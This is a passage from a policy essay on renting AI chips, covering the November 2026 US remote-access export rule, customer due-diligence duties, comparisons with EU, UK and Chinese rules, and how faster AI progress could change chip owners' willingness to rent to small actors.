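If the three imaginary buyers had their headquarters in China, they would compare with the threshold as follows:

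| Buyer | H100s rented | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, $10,000 once | 8 | 127,000 | 1% |
| Firm, $1 million a year | 40 | 633,000 | 5% |
| Lab, $1 billion a month | 500,000 | 7.9 billion | 660 times |

The first two seem safe, but this depends on whose computing BIS adds together. Wiley says the threshold applies to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of computing supplied to "companies", and BIS's introduction uses both forms. If each customer counts separately, a data centre can serve any number of small Chinese firms. If all Chinese customers count together, the nineteenth firm with 40 H100s pushes the data centre over the limit, and the operator has good reason to refuse small Chinese customers or accept only the most profitable ones.

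The threshold also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data between them as though they were one facility. An operator with several modest sites could exceed the threshold even if no single site comes near it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points for companies to raise with BIS. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

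### What a provider must check

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. In practice, a data centre has to find out where a large customer is headquartered, who owns it, and whether it is renting for someone else. This is effectively a KYC duty, but it is enforced through the threat of punishment for exporting without a licence and doesn't require a report on each customer.

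A provider can't protect itself by not asking. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. The rule also covers indirect access. If a start-up in Jakarta rents 2,000 chips and sublets most of them to a Chinese lab, the provider may have broken the rule. This gives providers a new reason to ban the subletting that helped some small actors in the spring.

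BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on all advanced chips going to their countries. This possibility adds to the pressure on providers.

### Exemptions and deadlines

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers these less of a threat. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for example, could keep renting chips abroad to recommend videos, but would need a licence to train or run a large language model on the same number of chips.

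This will be difficult to enforce, because a provider of bare chips normally can't see the customer's software, and a big recommender system can also use thousands of chips. A careful provider will probably want a written promise from the customer and some way to verify it.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December 2026 if they meet certain conditions, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's research by the news site AIAIAI.FYI. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", which is understandable because BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover such rentals.

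### Five countries where ordinary customers may feel it

The second part of the rule can affect customers with no connection to China. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies headquartered in the US or with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

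A Malaysian neocloud therefore needs a licence to expand, but Amazon doesn't need one to send the same chips to its own data centre in Malaysia. American clouds gain customers while their local competitors wait for licences. A small firm in Kuala Lumpur could find fewer local sellers as a result, and if it has to switch to a hyperscaler, it may pay more than three times as much for each H100.

In the short run, the rule has had an opposite effect, because the capacity that Chinese tenants lost was offered to American buyers, which helped lower B300 rents in November. The rule has therefore made chips slightly cheaper to rent for a small American firm, but it may make them more expensive for a Brazilian one.

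### What Congress may add

The rule could change again soon. It is an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

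The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a clearer legal basis. The bill would add remote access to the 2018 export control law, so that BIS could license the use of a chip over a network as it does the shipment of one. BIS would no longer need to connect each rental to an export or transfer, and operators could no longer argue that they hadn't moved anything. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it still wasn't law in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among pending legislation. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although a new Congress could take it up again.

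Such rules could also pass as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. The Senate's 2025 version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators removed it that December. Stricter chip controls were under discussion again on 3 December 2026, and lawmakers were looking for President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

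The US government loosened its rules for some chip sales to China ten months before it tightened them for rentals. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell chips to China, up to roughly the level of the H200.

### What Chinese labs rented, and what they built

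Chinese AI labs are the best test of whether renting can replace owning, because for years the law barred them from buying the chips but let them rent. Several benefited from renting. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models. DeepSeek was an exception, according to the same report, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips and trained in China.

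Smaller companies rented chips too. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet would have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. At eight chips each, that is 2,400 chips, about three times the new threshold if they were H100s. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, roughly seven times the threshold. Both rentals would now need a licence, though they were far smaller than a leading American lab's.

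Nobody has published a reliable total. Parekh, summarising a November 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, writes that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. He adds that the US government had largely chosen this arrangement, for good reasons.

SemiAnalysis offers two partial measures. The 300 megawatts of capacity that needed new tenants after the rule could power about 144,000 GB300s at the firm's usual ratio of chips to power. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At $10 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 144,000 chips for one year, or 48,000 for three years. The two 144,000 figures probably match by luck, since the count doesn't include contract lengths, but tens of thousands of chips seems a safe minimum. Rentals that continue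 until the February deadline would add to it.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up inside China. If they are right, Chinese companies can use several times more restricted computing at home than the rule has so far displaced abroad, and a rule on foreign data centres does nothing about the chips already in China.

Chinese companies valued the rentals. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays three unnamed people's account that companies were contacting foreign data centres a week before the rule took effect, to reserve capacity while they still could. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so, and smaller labs were considering South-East Asia.

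The most concrete estimate of the harm from losing overseas compute concerns Moonshot, the lab behind the open-weight Kimi models. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, this means that overseas chips supply about half of what Moonshot uses. The forecast comes from inside an affected company, and Moonshot might do better by buying Chinese chips or obtaining licences. Still, a lab that rents half its compute can be set back by a decision made in a country where it neither owns nor rents chips.

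This would also affect small actors elsewhere. If major Kimi releases came once a year instead of every six months, the newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Other labs' models would partly make up for this, but several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies subject to the same rule.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train their models at home and run them abroad. Open weights make running them abroad easy, because a host in Singapore or California can download a Kimi model and sell tokens from it without any Chinese company renting the chips.

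### Duties in the EU, the UK and China

No other large jurisdiction has a rule quite like the American one. The EU's AI Act places duties on model developers, but not on the clouds that rent them chips. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations carries "systemic risk", and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The UK has no comparable threshold in law and, beyond ordinary sanctions rules, no general duty on clouds to identify customers who rent AI chips.

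China has stricter identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real names for many online services, and Chinese clouds verify customers before renting them a server. Companies offering generative AI to the public may also have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

| | Who has the duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries |
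| US proposal of January 2024 (not in force) | American clouds and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer; separately, large training runs |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | More than $10^{25}$ operations in training |
| UK | No specific duty on compute providers | None |
| China | Clouds and public AI services | Opening an account; launching a public service |

So none of the Western laws in the table requires a cloud to do AI-specific checks on a small European firm that rents 40 H100s to run someone else's model.

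### Why training thresholds miss inference

Most of these thresholds date from when capability came almost entirely from training. They are based on the assumption that a dangerous model needs one enormous training run, which only a few companies can afford and which a cloud provider would almost certainly notice. As Ord argued, inference scaling weakens that assumption.

The EU's threshold, for instance, counts compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but not compute used after the developer releases the model. A customer could buy 100,000 answers of 100 million tokens each, at about $10^{20}$ operations per answer. This would use as much compute as the EU's threshold for a model, but no training rule would apply.

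BIS avoided part of this problem by counting chips instead of operations. Its stated aim is to limit the computing available for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese lab that rents 10,000 chips needs a licence for any use except recommender systems. But the limit is much tighter for training than for inference.

A Chinese customer with 750 H100s would be just under the threshold. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips perform about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. They would take more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, so nobody will train a frontier model on them. But the customer could train a model that would have been good two years ago. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. That is about five months on 750 chips.

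At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for MiniMax, the same chips would process about 120 billion tokens a day. If one token in nine is output, that is enough for about 136 reasoning runs of 100 million output tokens each.

Inference is also easy to split across unconnected sites, because copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, as chips training a model together do. A customer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and run ten times as many queries as with one, without any operator exceeding the permitted amount. BIS could try to treat the ten sites as linked if the customer's own software divided the work among them, but none of the operators would know about the other nine.

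### Could a rule close the gap?

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. A limit of 1,200,000 TPP would cover a customer renting 76 H100s for about $2 million a year. But that is nearly twice as many chips as the firm with $1 million can rent, and eight chips are enough for many deep runs. A threshold low enough to cover modest inference would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid.

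Adding up a customer's rentals across providers would address splitting more directly. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and it's a crime to break up a deposit to stay below that figure. A similar rule for compute would need a shared register of who rents how much from whom, including from clouds in other countries. The register would be large and sensitive, and a customer could still hide behind shell companies.

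A regulator could also combine training and inference in one number. Under the rule of thumb that Ord later dropped, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations and run with 100 times its usual inference would count as 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.4 orders of magnitude, above the old US threshold. But the amount of training that extra inference can replace varies from task to task, and a provider of bare chips can't see how much computation a customer's model uses for each answer.

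If something went wrong, identity checks with no minimum, as in the 2024 proposal, would at least let investigators find out who had rented the chips. They wouldn't show a cloud provider whether a customer with eight GPUs was designing a virus or sorting invoices. Checks on the content of questions might, but they don't cover an open-weight model running on a rented machine.

Each of these measures would cost small actors proportionally more than large ones. If a thorough check of a customer's ownership costs $5,000 in lawyers' time, that is trivial on a $20 million contract but half the budget of the person with $10,000. A provider would either pass on the cost or stop accepting small orders, as some neoclouds had already done without any legal pressure. An automated ID check is far cheaper, so a sensible scheme would require the thorough check only for big customers, as the November rule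 effectively does.

Privacy is a more serious objection to the cheap checks. A cloud can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners makes it collect everyone's details. Journalists, dissidents and companies with secret projects have good reasons not to appear in such records, which thieves can steal and governments can demand. The records would also do little to prevent a harmful inference run.

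Customers can also avoid rules on American clouds by switching to foreign ones. The 2024 proposal covered only American clouds and their resellers, so a Chinese lab could have moved to a Malaysian cloud and used the same Nvidia chips without any checks. Egan and Heim had anticipated this, so they wanted other countries to adopt matching schemes. The November rule avoids the problem by applying to any cloud that buys the chips. It works only as long as the best chips depend on American technology, and it gives every customer refused under it a reason to pay for a Chinese alternative.

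## Would renting still work if AI progress became very fast?

In 2026, people have paid about $2 to $15 to rent a good AI chip for an hour. If AI systems could do most of the work of AI research, that hour might be worth ten times as much to a company that could use it for such research. Owners would then have to reconsider how many chips to rent out, and tenants' protection would depend on their contracts.

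### How close is automated AI research?

Early in 2026, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. By November, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

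Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The estimate surprised them, because three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

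The speed-up is an outside estimate for one company, and the dates are extrapolations from it and from similar data. The group's record is mixed, with one forecast too fast and the next too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is more definite. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, he predicted superintelligence in 2028 in the same letter that reported a 65% loss for the third quarter. His fund is betting on Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in fast progress.

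The best-known sceptics also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs while clinical trials still take years. The three researchers also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

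That result is compatible with METR's estimate, since agents could double a team's speed by writing code and running experiments even if they couldn't produce a good paper on their own. But the superhuman researcher in the forecasts would need to do both.

### The keep-or-rent rule when chips gain value

In the earlier example, an owner's uses for its chips were worth between $12 and $2 an hour, and at a rent of $5 it rented out 25% of them. Suppose faster progress multiplies the value of every internal use by $a$ and the rent by $b$. If renting out a chip does $h$ dollars of harm an hour by helping rivals, the share of chips the owner keeps is

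$$x = 1.2 - \frac{5b - h}{10a}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. If internal value doubles and the rent stays at $5, the owner keeps 97.5% of its chips. If the rent doubles as well, it keeps only 72.5%, slightly less than before, because $0.50 of harm matters less beside a $10 rent.

| Value of internal uses | Rent per hour | Harm per hour | Share rented out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $5 | $0.50 | 25% |
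| 2 times | $5 | $0.50 | 2.5% |
| 2 times | $10 | $0.50 | 27.5% |
| 10 times | $25 | $0.50 | 4.5% |
| 10 times | $50 | $0.50 | 29.5% |
| 10 times | $50 | $30 | 0% |
| 5 times | $50 | $0.50 | 79% |

Whether renting still works after a jump in AI progress depends on whether the owner's uses for compute gain value faster than everyone else's, since other people's uses determine the rent. The size of the jump hardly matters by itself.

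However, small actors could be priced out even if owners rented out as many chips as ever. The person with $10,000 pays $1,500 for a run of 100 million tokens, and by the earlier estimate, about $870 of that goes toward compute and infrastructure. If that part rose tenfold and the rest stayed the same, the run would cost $9,330, nearly everything they have. On Claude Fable 5.2, the cost of the same run would rise from $4,000 to about $25,000.

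### Why owners' uses might gain value faster

The most obvious reason renting might stop working is that some companies have better models than they sell. An hour of chip time is worth more to someone running one of those models than to a tenant who can't get it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. There is also public evidence of the gap, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

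Anthropic and OpenAI own very few chips. Their secret models give them a reason to rent more, and a chip owner without such a model has a reason to rent to them. A secret model is a reason to stop renting out chips only for a company that has both, as Google does. Labs that rent chips then face a similar choice between using them for research and selling tokens to customers. This choice affects small actors more than the chip owners' choice does, because small actors get most of their AI reasoning by buying tokens.

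Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that labs will increasingly choose research. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and products, secure its cloud partners' systems, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work delays the next model. Patel thinks a lab close to superintelligence would expect to make far more money by getting there first than by selling more of its current model. The same release delay would also leave public models further behind internal ones as progress sped up. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month delay would be equivalent to eight months at the old pace.

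This is a prediction about incentives, and labs are still selling strong models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But there is already commercial pressure to hold models back. In *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙 summarises reporting by The Information that some investors had warned developers Anthropic might save its best technology for its own applications. Anthropic already competes with customers such as the design company Canva, and it doesn't have to weaken a model for its own products as it does for outside users. However, selling access to models earns Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars, and a market leader that cut off its competitors would invite a large antitrust investigation.

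A model's developer can also use compute in a way that others can't fully match. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes a loop in which a developer gives a model a lot of inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its final model played at about the level of a human professional even without searching ahead.

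A developer could use inference to generate training data for a better model, then repeat the process with that model. Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models, where progress might stall after a few rounds. If it does work, the developer gets a better model from its inference, while a customer, who usually can't train on the output they buy, gets only an answer.

Fear of rivals could also matter more, because a rival with enough rented chips might automate its own research and overtake the owner within months. At a rent of $50, the owner in the table would stop renting to rivals once the harm reached $30 an hour. But if a rival could replace 90% of the refused chips elsewhere, refusing would prevent only a tenth of the harm, so the full harm would have to reach $300 an hour before refusing made sense.

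If the sceptics are right that hospitals, banks and factories will adopt AI slowly, demand for chips from these institutions will also grow slowly. But a lab can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately. So if AI research turns out to be easy to automate, slow adoption elsewhere would widen the gap between what a chip is worth inside a lab and what most outsiders can pay.

### Why owners might keep renting

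The rent depends on the highest bidders, many of which are labs that don't own chips. If automated research made an hour of chip time worth $100 to Google, it would probably be worth a similar amount to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would bid accordingly. An owner with a weak model would then make more by renting its chips to them than by using the chips itself, as in the last row of the table.

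Neoclouds have even less choice about renting out their chips. Most have no leading model, so their own uses for the chips are worth very little, and they have debts to repay. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that CoreWeave was struggling with its debt in October as interest rates rose.

Long contracts also slow an owner's withdrawal from the rental market. Suppose the owner in the example has 100,000 chips and rents out 25,000, and then the value of using chips internally doubles while the rent stays at $5. The owner would now prefer to rent out only 2,500, but if it has committed 15,000 to tenants on contracts it can't cancel, it has to keep renting out at least that many. Large labs and hyperscalers hold most of these contracts, however, so small actors would benefit only if those tenants kept selling tokens.

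Competition has so far pushed labs to sell. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, and that the strongest models' share of all tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Leads have also been short. The top position on LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences, changed hands 21 times in 39 months (心怡, 2026, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*). So a lab that stopped selling its best model would usually have lost customers to a similar model within months.

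This evidence comes from a period when labs needed revenue to pay for their next models, so it may not tell us much about a lab that expected to be far ahead by the following summer. Even a lab that is willing to sell may lack the capacity. Huxiu's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini from around March 2026 because Meta wanted more than Google could provide. If Meta can't buy all the tokens it wants, a smaller customer's money is unlikely to be enough in a worse shortage.

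### Ord's feedback loop

Fast progress could also change who has money to spend on chips. In a Forethought essay, Ord considers the first AI systems that can do a human's job. If running them costs much less than employing a person, whoever controls them can make a large profit from their work and spend it on renting more chips to run more copies, which increases the profit further.

Suppose a copy does work worth $w$ an hour and runs on $k$ chips, each rented for $r$ an hour. If all of its earnings go into more compute, each hour of work pays for

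$$\frac{w}{rk}$$

more hours of work. With $w$ at $50, one chip per copy and a rent of $5, that is ten. Ten hours of work then pay for a hundred, and so on, until the company runs out of chips to rent.

Spare chips would run out quickly, since new ones take months to arrive. Companies running copies would compete for the existing chips and push up the rent until an extra copy earned no profit, which happens at $r = w/k$, or $50 an hour in the example. In practice the rent would peak somewhat lower, because the copies would finish the most valuable work and move on to less valuable tasks. But a small firm that earns $8 from an hour of chip time would have to stop renting long before the rent peaked.

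Most of the profit would then go to the owners of the chips. An owner renting out 25,000 of them would collect $1.25 million an hour instead of $125,000, for almost the same running costs. This would happen even in a completely open market, where owners refused no one and didn't favour their own products. Companies that hadn't bought chips before the jump would pay the higher rent to those that had. Owning chips is therefore a kind of insurance against a rise in their value.

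An open market also wouldn't help small actors catch up. The lab in the earlier examples spends $12 billion a year renting chips, which is 12,000 times the small firm's $1 million. If both reinvested at the same rate of return, the lab would still have 12,000 times as much. If the number of chips is fixed while the budgets of big buyers rise tenfold, a person who still has $10,000 gets roughly a tenth as many chip-hours. Ord pointed out that people had grown used to paying about a dollar a day for the same AI as everyone else. Inference scaling was already ending that in early 2025, when OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

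Ord thought expensive inference would weaken the loop. If each copy needed ten chips, it would cost $50 an hour to do $50 of work, leaving no profit to reinvest. If it needed a hundred chips, the same work would cost $500. Heavy inference also limits the number of copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each answer took 100 times as much inference, those chips could run only 1% as many.

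That would give governments and researchers some time, though perhaps not much, to study such a system before it spread. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a copy that costs $500 an hour at first would cost $50 after 12 to 17 months.

A mild version of the loop may already be under way. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.5 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg figures that 龙 cites. It reached $17.0 billion in the third, and more than half of that went toward compute and infrastructure. Rents for the newest chips rose over the same months. But expensive memory and slow deliveries also raised rents, and B300 rents fell in November once more capacity reached the market. At full strength, the loop would have absorbed that capacity without a fall in price.

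### How quickly access could end

Nobody has seen how rental contracts hold up during very fast progress, so what follows is mostly reasoning from their terms. The terms differ enormously in how much warning a tenant gets:

| Type of access | How soon a provider could end or restrict it |
|---|---|
| Spot rental | Within seconds or minutes |
| On-demand rental | At short notice, or by having no room when a customer restarts a machine |
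| Closed-model tokens | At once through lower limits, usually with longer notice for retiring a model |
| Contract with a 90-day exit clause | 90 days after any initial period in which nobody can cancel |
| Fixed term with no exit clause | At the end of the term, unless the provider breaks the contract |

Spot tenants would lose their machines first. Amazon normally gives them two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back, and Azure can give as little as 30 seconds. That is long enough to save some work, but not to find another machine. A job that saves its progress every ten minutes can survive many such interruptions as long as spare capacity keeps returning, but it won't return if owners find better uses for every chip.

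A 90-day exit clause, like the one SpaceX has with its largest tenants, gives a tenant time to look for replacement compute, but perhaps not enough to get it. If the tenant had to order new B300s when it received notice, they would arrive 26 to 40 weeks later, about 13 to 27 weeks after it lost the rented chips. If AI were progressing at twice its historical pace, the tenant would miss the equivalent of six months to a year of ordinary progress.

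A contract that neither side can cancel for a fixed period is safer, but only if the provider would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose a tenant has a year left on a chip rented at $5 an hour when the market rent jumps to $50. The provider would gain $394,200 over the year by taking the chip back and renting it to someone else. Courts would normally make it compensate the tenant for the higher cost of a replacement, which would offset the gain. But cloud contracts often cap damages. If the cap were one year's fees, the provider would owe only $43,800 and would still make a large profit. Its reputation would suffer, but that might not stop a company that believed the next few months would decide the AI race.

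A government can override any of these arrangements. In June, for example, the US order against foreign users of Claude Fable 5 cut off every customer. In an emergency, a government might also want chips for itself. The US Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress has to renew periodically, was written to let the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. It also protects suppliers from damages when they break other contracts to comply. Such an order to a data centre could displace a tenant who had paid years in advance. Large labs might keep their chips because they were doing the government's work, while tenants with no defence role lost theirs.

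### What a tenant can do

The person with one hard problem has the least to worry about, because their run takes between two days and four weeks and nobody can take back the answer afterwards. If they expect prices to jump, they should run it now, unless they would gain more by waiting for a better model.

The firm with a steady stream of questions can try to negotiate a contract that only it can cancel, but this would be expensive. In the earlier example of an owner unsure of its own demand, renting out a chip for $5 an hour was worth an average of $6.75 an hour to the owner if it could take the chip back. Without that right, the owner would have to charge $7.25, or 45% more, to be equally well off. The firm can get cheaper protection by spreading its machines over several providers and contract dates, so that it never has to replace them all at once.

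Financial contracts tied to chip rental prices could also help. A firm that bought one would receive money when rents rose and could use it to pay the higher price. But the money would be of little use if no provider had a chip to rent.

A more reliable fallback is a model that the firm can run on its own hardware. According to Patience, Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open in October, and the model runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. They would be far slower than a rack of B300s, and the model would fall further behind the frontier every month. But no compute provider could cut off the firm's access to it, so the firm could keep its most important work going while it looked for something better.

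A lab that rents $1 billion of chips a month can't protect itself this way. It needs long contracts without exit clauses, enough money to keep bidding if rents rise, and eventually chips of its own. It might also own a share of the company it rents from, or give that company a share of its profits, so that the company loses money by cutting it off.

### Rules that could keep models on sale

Small actors depend heavily on what labs choose to sell, so some proposals for slowing AI down would also protect their access. Amodei has suggested making a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also require the lab to sell the model publicly for at least 90 days of that time. Labs would then have a strong reason to release their best models, because they couldn't use them for research otherwise. People who think those models are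 too dangerous to release would object, but Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous when a lab uses it to build its successor.

Patel's rule would leave one important gap between labs and their customers. It would let labs block the public version from helping with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. A small research group could buy access to the model and still not get the help that would make an hour of compute most valuable.

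In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish how they divide their compute and move much of it from research to customers. In their example, a lab that slows down cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. These figures are illustrative, but a shift of that size would give customers 2.7 times as much compute and probably lower the price of tokens. Outside auditors would check the published figures. They would also have to look beyond the lab's own records, because a lab could report that it had cut its research but continue it on chips rented by another company.
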